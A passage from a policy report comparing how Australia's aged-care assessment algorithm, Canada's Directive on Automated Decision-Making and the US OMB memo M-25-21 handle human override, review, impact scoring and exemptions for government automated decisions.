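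Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported his view that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate, but his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

Anderson made 10 recommendations, including changing the law to let assessment officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted that recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases, which the government expects to open in January 2027. The government has also ordered an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, due for publication in the first half of 2027. Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job", but by October he and the health minister, Mark Butler, had conceded that the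 assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

In November, a Senate committee investigating Support at Home called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report. Assessors still have to accept the tool's result.

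### Overriding before a decision and reviewing after it

An override corrects a result before the person receives it. A review starts from a decision that already applies to her, and she has to challenge it. The government's planned referral route has features of both:

| | Override by the assessor | Planned referral to the department | Internal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Assessor | Assessment organisation | Older person or her registered supporter, in writing within 28 days |
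| Who decides | Assessor or the official who signs | Head of the department | Department |
| Who bears the delay | Assessor, who spends extra time on the case | Older person, unless she receives funding in the meantime | Older person |

Internal review can take up to 90 days. In that time, someone placed one class too low goes without about $1,300 to $4,900 worth of care, and a later correction cannot replace the showers or meals they missed. Seeking a review is hardest for people like the woman with dementia in the earlier example, who would have to understand the notice, see that the class was too low and write to the department within four weeks, or have a supporter who could do it for her.

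It is also unclear how much a reviewer can change. If section 81-10 allows only the class that the algorithm produces, a reviewer in the department presumably must follow it too. Reviewers could correct a wrong answer and run the tool again, but they could not change the result because they thought the tool undervalued dementia. The 132 changed decisions do not settle this without the reasons for each change. The government planned new legislation for the referral route, which suggests that even the head of the department cannot currently replace a result.

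If staff can override a result before a decision is made, they can correct both overfunding and underfunding. People who receive too much funding have little reason to request a review, so reviews will tend to raise spending without recovering money for anyone on the waiting list. But unrestricted overrides could bring back the regional differences that Pugh described.

As a compromise, the department could immediately pay the funding class the assessor chose, require written reasons and check a sample of overrides afterwards. It would then bear the cost of delay, since it would pay for some overrides that it later rejected. It already collects reasons through the software and monitors how contractors use the override function, so it has much of what it would need.

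### Would assessors do better than the algorithm?

The department and its critics disagree largely about whether assessors or the algorithm place people in the right class more often. The best test of a class is whether it pays for the care a person needs. According to the article on Open Forum, researchers would ideally test this by assessing many people, finding out what care they need, and checking whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done so for the IAT. Instead, experts used people's answers to the questionnaire to estimate the support they would need. Comparing the algorithm with an assessor therefore means comparing two estimates, unless someone also follows up what happened to the person.

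Researchers could send two assessors separately to the same people and have each record her own choice of class before seeing the tool's result. If the assessors often disagreed with each other while the algorithm gave the same class from both sets of answers, the department's case for consistency would be much stronger. Clinicians who did not know whether an assessor or the algorithm had proposed each class could then read the full files, including the free-text notes, and choose the better one. Researchers could also follow the same people for a year and record hospital stays, moves into nursing homes and unspent funding.

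The department may already have data for a cheaper study. Its May 2025 guidance still let assessors adjust results, so records from that period could show how often they did, whether they raised or lowered the class, and how much this varied by region. Simply comparing outcomes for people with adjusted and unadjusted results would be misleading, because assessors probably adjusted results most often in unusual or severe cases. Comparing people whose results were adjusted with similar people assessed after 1 November 2025 would help, although the algorithm and the program also changed.

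No such comparison appears to be public. Officials could not tell the Senate how often the people who sign the decisions had challenged the algorithm's result. The department's October release covers how the algorithm calculates a class, not whether that class meets the person's needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has asked the government to confirm that its planned evaluation of Support at Home will examine whether people receive appropriate funding for all their care needs.

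## Canada's directive: human involvement scaled to impact

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. Australia's government promised a similar general framework after Robodebt but has yet to deliver it. Under the Canadian directive, a department must score a system's risks before using it, and the score determines how closely people must be involved. A system with a low score may decide cases by itself, but if the score is more than half the maximum, a person must make the final decision.

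The government has amended the directive three times, most recently on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest changes were meant to make systems more transparent, strengthen the accountability of senior officials, and improve testing and monitoring.

### Which systems fall under it

The directive applies when a system makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only recommend, score or summarise, even if an officer makes the final decision. An official's signature therefore cannot exempt a system from the rules, though it might in Australia.

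The guide's examples include software that ranks job applicants, matches records whose details differ slightly, or estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as an administrative decision, so the directive could apply to a system like the Dutch childcare model as soon as it selected a file.

Systems that follow fixed rules fall under the directive if the rules replace or assist judgement. The guide exempts software that only automates a calculation or applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. In Rosa's case, comparing her $900 with the $500 limit would be exempt, but refusing her without considering hardship would not, because the program would be replacing someone's discretion.

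Robodebt shows a weakness in this exemption, because its averaging was only a calculation. Officials who wrongly believe their formula follows the statute will probably also believe the directive does not apply to it, and so skip the legal consultation that might have corrected them.

About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it. This is a significant gap because the agency both collects tax and pays the country's main child benefit, the same combination of roles the Dutch tax authority had. The directive also does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems, although the government asks departments to follow as much of it as they can when they use those systems for administrative decisions. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government review board for an exception.

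The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones that they significantly modify, for example by using them on a new group of clients. It also covers pilots that affect real people. Systems that already existed when the latest amendments took effect had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by the consultancy Button.

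### How answers become a score

A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the result. Unlike the US federal impact assessment and the EU's fundamental rights assessment, it produces a numerical score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) describes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

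Suppose that Rosa's department replaces its program with a learned model that recommends granting or refusing each claim. The maximum scores below are real, but the answers and their points are invented:

| Risk area | Answers about the model | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Many claimants belong to disadvantaged groups | 12 | 22 |
| System | A contractor built it, and it recommends a result for each claim | 9 | 17 |
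| Algorithm | It learned from past claims and can only partly explain its output | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | Whether someone receives income support | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong refusal can leave a person without money for food or rent | 28 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information from the tax office | 30 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 92 | 169 |

The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted and what it has done about data quality, fair procedure and privacy. The raw impact score drops by 15% only if the mitigation score is at least 80%. If the department scores 56 of the 77 mitigation points, or 73%, its impact score stays at 92, which is 54% of the maximum.

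Scores up to 25% put a system at Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% at Level III (high), and higher scores at Level IV (very high). The model is at Level III, so a person must make the final decision on Rosa's claim.

Suppose the department consults more groups and improves its audit trail, earning six more mitigation points. Its mitigation score is now 62 out of 77, which is above 80%, so the system's raw score of 92 is reduced by 15% to 78.2, or 46%. The model drops to Level II and may refuse Rosa by itself, although a wrong refusal would hurt her just as much as before. The same could happen to any system with a raw score between 87 and 99.

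There is a case for the discount, because good data and a usable route of appeal make harm less likely, and departments need some incentive to invest in them. But the rule treats better decisions as a substitute for human judgement, and a system that decides better does not necessarily need less of it. Departments also get the full discount at 62 points and none at 61, so a team just below the threshold has an obvious incentive to revise its answers.

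Among the risk areas, data carries more points than impact. A system that received every possible point for its impact and for the type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other areas before the directive required a person to make the final decision. Simple programs can do great harm, as Robodebt did, but they score few points for algorithmic complexity.

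The instructions also require teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk on the risk questions. For example, a department that has bought a product and cannot tell whether its output is explainable would receive a lower risk score than one that has checked and found that it isn't.

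### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, proposed these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that a system makes or assists the decision | Same as Level I | Notice must also direct people to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
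| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Training | General, according to the employee's role | Same as Level I | Also technical, and repeated | Same as Level III |
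| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a program, and a deputy head is the top official of a department. From Level II up, the department must also analyse how the system could affect different groups of people.

The adopted text differs from the draft in places. Before either was written, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at the higher impact levels. The draft added that this person must review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. Australia's aged-care assessors can currently review a system's results but not override them.

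The requirement to explain a refusal could help reviewers as well as claimants. Under the draft, the department would have to tell the person which main factors led to the system's output and how officers used that output. The Dutch officials who checked childcare applications could not have written this explanation. A department that has to give claimants these factors would have little reason to hide them from its officials.

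The draft would also have departments record complaints and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct faults. Australia's health department, by contrast, monitored overrides in aged care mainly to catch improper ones. If Canadian officials overrode a tool's refusals far more often for one group of applicants than for others, that would be a reason to examine the tool.

At Levels I and II, people check the system's general quality and can step in when needed, which is closer to a human on the loop. No one has to read Rosa's claim before the refusal goes out, and she would receive an individual explanation only afterwards.

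### What departments have published

Departments post their results on the government's Open Government Portal. The entries cover a wide range of work:

| System | Department | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of vaccination records in the ArriveCAN travel app | Public Health Agency | October 2021 |
| Automation for privately sponsored refugee applications | Immigration | December 2022 |
| Mental health benefit | Veterans Affairs | December 2022 |
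| Automation supporting disability benefit decisions | Veterans Affairs | January 2024 |
| Smartphone reporting to border officials, with facial recognition | Border Services | November 2024 |

Some published systems affect the government's own staff. The Treasury Board Secretariat assessed its own staffing pilot, which used a product called Knockri, according to the Open Government Portal. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, describes an assistant that searches pay policies and writes summaries for the advisers who resolve pay cases (*GC HR and Pay*, 2026). The department had earlier assessed a prototype AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases at Level II (Public Services and Procurement Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*).

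The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning tool for employment insurance work a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which placed it at Level I, the lowest level. At the time, the directive did not require peer review, analysis of effects on different groups, or notice to claimants at that level. Officers handled the recalculation of claims, so the case differed from MiDAS, but claimants had no right under the directive to know that their files had passed through the tool. The 2024 draft proposed a notice even at Level I.

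Comparing levels across years is risky. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat has changed the questions and scoring several times and that its staff call the assessment a work in progress. The pay assistant's Level II comes from an old version of the questionnaire, so the same answers might not give the same level today.

### Visa triage and the Federal Court

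The immigration department published an assessment of its triage of overseas visitor visa applications in January 2022 and updated the entry three years later, according to the Open Government Portal. The system uses patterns to sort applications by apparent complexity. It can find the most routine applicants eligible without an officer's help, and an officer then checks for any reason, such as a criminal record, to keep them out of Canada. Officers assess the remaining applications in full. The department's main assurance is that the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

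The directive still applies, because it covers partial automation and protects people outside Canada as well as Canadians. Triage falls outside the directive only if legislation defines the sorting rules and they need no interpretation, as with age or province of residence, but here a model does the sorting. At impact Level II, the system may find an applicant eligible by itself. Under the draft's wording for Level III, an officer would have to review that finding for accuracy, which would remove much of the time saved.

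The assurance about refusals has some value, but it does not show whether the triage is fair. An application that the model does not approve goes to an officer, who may ask for more evidence or refuse it, while a similar application in the routine group avoids that scrutiny. If the model learned from past decisions, it could reproduce officers' old suspicions, as Amsterdam's could, and keep sending applicants from certain countries to the slower queue, even though an officer would still be responsible for every refusal. The same questions apply to a second analytics project, on visitor records, for which the department has since published an assessment (Open Government Portal).

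Applicants who suspect that software shaped a refusal can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook, a tool that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet so officers can work through them quickly. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI. Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He held that it did not matter whether AI had helped assemble the material, because the court's task was to decide whether the refusal was reasonable and the procedure fair.

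This approach makes sense for a single case, because a bad refusal is unlawful whether or not software contributed to it. But it does almost nothing to check how the model sorts applications. One applicant's file will not show that the model sends people from her country to closer scrutiny more often than others, and her claim will fail if the officer's letter is reasonable. The Dutch court in the SyRI case could consider the whole scheme because the challengers attacked the legislation behind it. A Canadian applicant would need statistics about other people's applications, which the department holds.

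The directive probably would not help her much in court. Canadian directives guide how officials use their discretion but are not truly legally binding, according to Mabkhout's *Directive*, a French-language law article that uses this directive as its example. A court may consider a department's failure to follow its own policy, but a missing assessment does not by itself invalidate a refusal.

### Self-scoring, late assessments and gaps in coverage

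The department that wants a system also answers the assessment questions about it. Earlier versions of the directive relied largely on trust in those answers, backed by publication and the possibility that the Secretariat would ask for evidence. In response to the fourth review, the government added more detailed questions and more space to explain impacts. The 2024 draft also proposed that peer reviewers examine the assessment, and that departments send the Secretariat a summary of how a system meets the directive before the system goes live.

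These changes address much of the objection, but not for the systems where scoring too low matters most. Level I requires no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I also avoids the experts who might have caught the mistake. At higher levels, the department may hire a contractor as its reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires relevant experience and a security clearance, which helps with competence more than independence. The Secretariat could inexpensively address the scoring problem by checking Level I assessments at random.

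The timing of publication is an older problem, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists among the issues to fix. AI Today's *Hill Times*, a summary of an analysis in an Ottawa political newspaper, reports that hundreds of systems still needed an assessment in the run-up to the June 2026 deadline. The number is second-hand and may be wrong, but even a much smaller backlog would mean that many systems had been affecting people without a published assessment. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) now also includes a public register of AI systems in use. Outsiders can compare the register with the published assessments and ask about systems that appear only in the register, though rule-based programs may be missing from both.

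In its *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged "critical gaps" and "blind spots" in the directive. The 2023 amendments widened its scope and added measures on bias testing and explanation. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group concerned with the safety of advanced AI, asked the government to go further with continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear power and aviation have comparable safeguards.

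A safety case would be excessive for a tool that searches pay policies, but it might suit a Level IV system. The adopted text does require ongoing monitoring for fairness, bias and effects on human rights, according to *Policy Summer Reading List*, a summary by the trade association IAB Canada. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to always consult on whether the directive applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

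Enforcement depends on the government's willingness to discipline its own departments. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how federal bodies manage money and staff. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences, although a separate compliance framework sets out penalties for institutions and individuals.

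Reforming the Privacy Act, the 1983 law on how federal bodies handle personal information, could give people firmer rights. The Secretariat consulted on reforms until 10 July 2026 and plans to report on the responses in the winter of 2026–27. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), the proposals would add duties on automated decisions to the Act, which applies to more than 250 institutions, compared with 97 under the directive.

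## The US federal memo on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the rules for high-impact AI in US federal agencies. The memo, dated 3 April and usually known as M-25-21, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. A use counts as high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects, and the agency must then follow seven minimum practices. This is a yes-or-no test, whereas Canadian departments score a system to find out how closely people must be involved.

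### Origins and current status

U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) required OMB to issue a memo within 270 days on how agencies buy and use AI. It also requires every agency to publish, within 180 days of the memo or any update, either a plan for following it or a statement that the agency neither uses AI nor expects to. OMB issued its first memo about two and a half years late. The Act called only for recommendations and best practices on matters such as discrimination, but OMB made its practices mandatory for the most consequential uses.

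The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to list their AI uses and, as far as practicable, publish the list. The text in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* limits this duty to five years, so it will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress renews it. The Act also directed OMB to consider the principles in the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), an executive order that agencies must still follow under M-25-21.

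M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memo that OMB issued in March 2024 under President Biden. According to FedScoop, M-24-10 required safeguards for AI it called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". President Trump ordered a revision as part of a policy of removing barriers to AI (White House, 2025), and OMB merged the two categories into one.

OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21 since. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still used the memo's definition of high-impact AI in a directive that took effect in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. In December 2025 OMB issued a separate memo on buying large language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts require compliance with its unbiased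 AI principles, and it lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change earlier documents and, for now, uses an existing statutory definition of AI for the new term, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It also started work on a new definition for Congress to consider. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different statute, so a new definition would change what the memo covers only if Congress also amended that statute or OMB revised the memo.

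### Which agencies and systems it covers

The memo applies to executive departments, the military, government corporations and independent regulators, but not to state agencies such as Michigan's. It covers new and existing AI, including AI that a contractor runs for an agency. If only part of a computer system relies on AI, the memo covers only that part.

National security systems, broadly those used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information, fall under other policies. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices or publish an inventory for their other systems either, although OMB encourages them to adopt the practices. The Department of Defense must apply the practices outside its national security systems, but does not have to list its individual AI uses.

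The memo also excludes AI that an agency is investigating. For example, it does not apply to a company's hiring software when a regulator examines whether the software breaks the law, but it does apply if the regulator then uses that software to examine other targets. The memo excludes basic research and the development of general testing standards as well.

The largest exclusion comes from OMB's definition of AI, which includes machine learning and generative AI but excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". People who commented on the 2024 memo had asked OMB to expressly include automated decision-making systems, but OMB (2024) replied that it had kept Congress's definition so that the memo would match the law.

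The memo would therefore not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt even if they had been US federal systems. It would have covered the Dutch childcare model, because that model learned from past applications. Australia's aged-care tool is harder to classify. The health department does not regard it as AI, but OMB says no system is too simple to qualify, whatever its model type or number of parameters. If the department derived the weights in the tool's regression equations from trial data, the tool might well qualify.

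OMB had a reason to keep the statutory term, since covering every program that applies a formula would bring in much of the government's software. But people harmed by an automated decision are no better off because officials wrote the rule by hand. Limiting the memo to the statutory term also lets agencies avoid all seven practices by replacing a learned model with fixed rules that do the same job less accurately. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering systems based on whether they replace or assist an official's judgement.

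### No rights for the public

In a footnote, OMB states that the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant cannot sue an agency for skipping an impact assessment or ignoring a deadline. She has to show that the decision broke some other law, such as the statute that created the benefit, the constitutional guarantee of due process that the Michigan claimants relied on, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside arbitrary agency action. A missing assessment could still be evidence that the agency had not thought the system through.

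Enforcement therefore stays inside the government. OMB can ask an agency for proof that it follows the practices, review the yearly inventories and request the paperwork behind a particular decision. Inspectors general can also check agencies against the memo. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's tax watchdog did so in 2026 and found that two of five high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no documented impact assessment. The memo provides for no fines, and no outside regulator like the Dutch one supervises compliance. OMB is also an awkward enforcer, because most of the memo urges agencies to adopt AI faster.

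### Officials, plans and deadlines

The memo sets most deadlines as a number of days after its date:

| Duty | Who must do it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency | 2 June 2025 |
| Set up an AI governance board | Large agencies | 2 July 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | Large agencies | 30 September 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan | Every agency | 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 |
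| Update internal policies and write one on generative AI | Every agency | 29 December 2025 |
| Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI | Every agency outside the intelligence community | 3 April 2026 |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every agency outside defence and intelligence | Every year |

"Large agencies" here means the two dozen covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the cabinet departments.

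The Chief AI Officer does most of the work. The officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, tracks those decisions, oversees compliance, arranges independent reviews and keeps the inventory. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The officer must also promote the use of AI across the agency, so the same person encourages officials to adopt a system and decides whether to waive a safeguard for it.

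The governance board gives other officials some say. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and its members must include representatives from the legal, privacy and civil rights offices. Lawyers with doubts about a system like Robodebt could raise them there with officials above the program's managers, although the memo doesn't require the board to approve individual uses.

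OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report a set of listed uses in the inventory on a single form, but they still had to report every high-impact use individually. The strategy must assess the agency's AI maturity and include a plan to reach its goals. OMB doesn't prescribe a maturity model, so an agency could use CNA's.

### High-impact AI and the principal basis test

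AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including sensitive government information.

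The test therefore considers both how much a decision relies on the AI's output and how serious the decision's consequences are. The consequences are usually easy to judge, but the memo does not define "principal basis", and a footnote adds that AI can be part of the process behind a serious decision without meeting the test.

Suppose a US federal agency were handling Rosa's claim. If a learned model refused her without anyone's involvement, its output would plainly be a principal basis for the refusal. If the model recommended refusal and an official signed the letter, whether its output was a principal basis would depend on how much the official relied on the recommendation. The signature alone would not rule out high-impact status, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. If the model only read the $900 off a scanned payslip and the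 official applied the law, most people would call the AI a clerical aid. But if it misread $90 as $900, its output would decide the case.

OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an output can qualify even if the official gave equal weight to something else. An agency could also test how much weight an output carries by having officials decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendation. If their decisions differed little from those of colleagues who had seen it, that would be some evidence that the output carried little weight. The memo does not require such evidence, and the federal personnel office has already interpreted the category narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it.

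In the memo, OMB defines the risks of AI more broadly than it defines high-impact use. The risks include those from AI that "merely informs" a decision, and those that arise when the people involved do not know how much the AI influenced the decision. But the seven practices are mandatory only for high-impact use. An official who does not realise that a ranking shaped her view of a file is unlikely to report that the ranking was a principal basis for her decision.

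To make the test easier to apply, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories:

| Field | Uses presumed to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and emergencies | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control |
| Robots and vehicles | Movements that could seriously injure people |
| Attack and defence | Measures that could seriously injure people |
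| Hazardous substances | Transport, design, development or use of dangerous chemicals and biological agents |
| Engineering | Design, construction or testing of things whose failure would endanger people |
| Health care | Diagnosis and treatment; medical devices; allocation of care under public insurance; insurance costs and underwriting |
| Government buildings | Access and security |
| Trade | Enforcement of sanctions and controls on exports, investment or shipping |
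| Speech | Blocking, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
| Law enforcement | Risk assessments of individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts, facial recognition, social media monitoring, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or permission to stay |
| Public places | Biometric searches that compare one person with many |
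| Services and benefits | Applications, eligibility, fraud detection, penalties and identity checks |
| Federal jobs | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal |
| Translation | Cases where the answer is legally binding or directly informs a decision |

If MiDAS had counted as AI, the category for services and benefits would cover almost everything it did, from detecting fraud to imposing penalties. The list is not exhaustive. For example, it does not mention choosing which tax returns to examine, but the AI uses that the Treasury's watchdog checked at the IRS helped the agency select its workload, and the IRS treated them as high-impact.

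The memo is inconsistent about which uses are presumed high-impact. In one section, OMB presumes that all uses in the 15 categories are high-impact and requires written documentation from any official who concludes otherwise. But the introduction to the list limits the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Under the second reading, an official who thinks an output carries little weight could conclude that the presumption never applied and that she had nothing to document. The first reading makes more sense, because otherwise the presumption would not help settle whether an output is a principal basis, which is the hardest part of the test to judge. DHS appears to read it the same way, since its inventory has a label for uses "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than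 it answers*.

### The seven minimum practices

If Rosa's department accepts that its model, which recommends granting or refusing each claim, is high-impact, it must do two things before launch. It must test the model in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, though the memo sets no pass mark, and it must prepare a plan for reducing the risks. If the vendor keeps the code and data secret, the department can query the service and study its answers, or send the vendor test data and receive the results. The vendor then learns what the test contains, so OMB's procurement recommendations advise agencies to check that vendors are not building their products around the test data.

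The second practice is an impact assessment, which the department must also complete before launch. It has to cover the model's purpose and expected benefit compared with the current process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and savings, and a schedule for reassessment. Where relevant, it must describe what the data contain about groups protected by discrimination law. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the model then looks for gaps, and the department must pass any comments to the person who decides whether to accept the risk and signs the assessment.

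The reviewer cannot block the system. If the memo had applied in Michigan, with the lawyer who advised against the fraud logic trees as reviewer, a named official would have had to sign after receiving his objection, and investigators could later have asked her why. OMB wants agencies to place this decision at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally with someone accountable for the program's results. That official knows the program well but may also have the most to gain from launching on time. Canada instead requires approval from more senior officials as the risk rises. It also makes departments publish their assessments, which the US memo does not require.

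After launch, the department must monitor the model through tests and periodic human review, and it decides how often to check. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the model, its data or the conditions of use, as well as effects that may violate privacy or civil rights law. For example, if the payroll file started dropping second surnames, good monitoring would show that certain claims had begun to fail.

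The fourth practice is training for the people who operate the AI. The training must be specific to the system, repeated periodically, and sufficient for them to interpret and act on its output. General instruction in how AI works would not be enough for Rosa's caseworker, who needs to know that this model does not account for hardship.

OMB describes the fifth practice, human oversight, in two sentences. An agency must provide oversight, intervention and accountability that are "suitable for high-impact use cases". It must also give the AI a fail-safe to limit the risk of significant harm, if one is practicable and fits the agency's existing practices. OMB explains in a footnote that some safety mechanisms have to act at once, so requiring a person to approve each activation would defeat their purpose. In a benefits system, a fail-safe might automatically hold back refusals when their number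 jumps after an update.

The word "suitable" leaves most of the decisions to the agency. The memo does not require a person to make the final decision, as Canada does at its higher impact levels, or to be able to override an output. It also does not specify what information or how much time a reviewer should have. The Dutch officials who could not see why the model had selected a file might have met the memo's requirement. An agency can set stricter rules. DHS, for example, prohibits staff from denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI outputs, MeriTalk reports.

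Sixth, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, "when appropriate". An agency may extend an existing appeal process, and it should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the person. The memo does not require agencies to tell people that AI played a part in a decision, explain the output to them, or wait for the result of an appeal before taking money. As Michigan showed, people rarely appeal if they never see a notice, so a right to appeal is a weak safeguard if agencies have no duty to notify people. Other laws may require a notice of the decision, but not necessarily one that mentions the AI.

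Finally, the department must let users and the public comment on the AI system where appropriate, and use the comments in its decisions about it. OMB suggests watching people use the system, publishing a request for comments, surveying people after a transaction and holding hearings. Some of these methods may need OMB approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how federal agencies collect information from the public. Having to get approval could discourage a small team from seeking comments.

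### Exemptions, waivers and shutting a system down

An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways:

| | Determination | Pilot | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | The use falls in a presumed category but does not meet the definition of high-impact | The program is limited in scale and duration | Following a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
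| Who decides | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
| What no longer applies | All seven practices | All seven, except where practicable | One or more practices, for one application or component |
| Later checks | The Chief AI Officer may reverse it at any time | Central tracking | Yearly certification; a new assessment after significant changes |
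| Publication | Summary and justification | None required | Summary and justification; report to OMB within 30 days |

The conditions for a waiver are fairly strict. Suppose a disaster agency wants to use a model to sort thousands of damage reports after a hurricane. Its Chief AI Officer could waive the requirement for public feedback if collecting it would delay rescues, but only on the basis of a written assessment of that model in that setting. The officer could not grant a blanket waiver for all emergency tools.

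A determination is easier to obtain than a waiver and removes more requirements. An ordinary official can make one, it lifts all seven practices at once, and it stays in force unless the Chief AI Officer reopens it. An agency that found the practices burdensome would therefore have more reason to argue that an output was not a principal basis than to apply for a waiver. The memo relies on publication to discourage this, because outsiders can read the justification and dispute it. The rules on reporting to OMB are less clear. Under the main text, the Chief AI Officer hands over determinations when OMB asks, but under a table at the end of the memo, agencies report all of them directly. An agency does not need to write a determination for a use outside the 15 categories.

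Pilots carry a different risk because the memo does not define "limited scale and duration". A pilot that denies real claims can harm people, and Canada's directive does cover such pilots. The US memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies, when possible, to let people opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, but someone who depends on a benefit may not feel free to refuse to take part.

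If a high-impact use does not follow the practices and has no exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. It must also plan how to stop high-impact AI that performs badly, and must end the use if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks. To shut down safely, a benefits agency would need enough trained staff to take over the work, because a sudden stop could leave claimants unpaid. The memo does not explain how to prepare for this.

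### The memo and CNA's 14 topics

Most of the topics in CNA's first domain have some counterpart in M-25-21, as a comparison with CNA's list shows:

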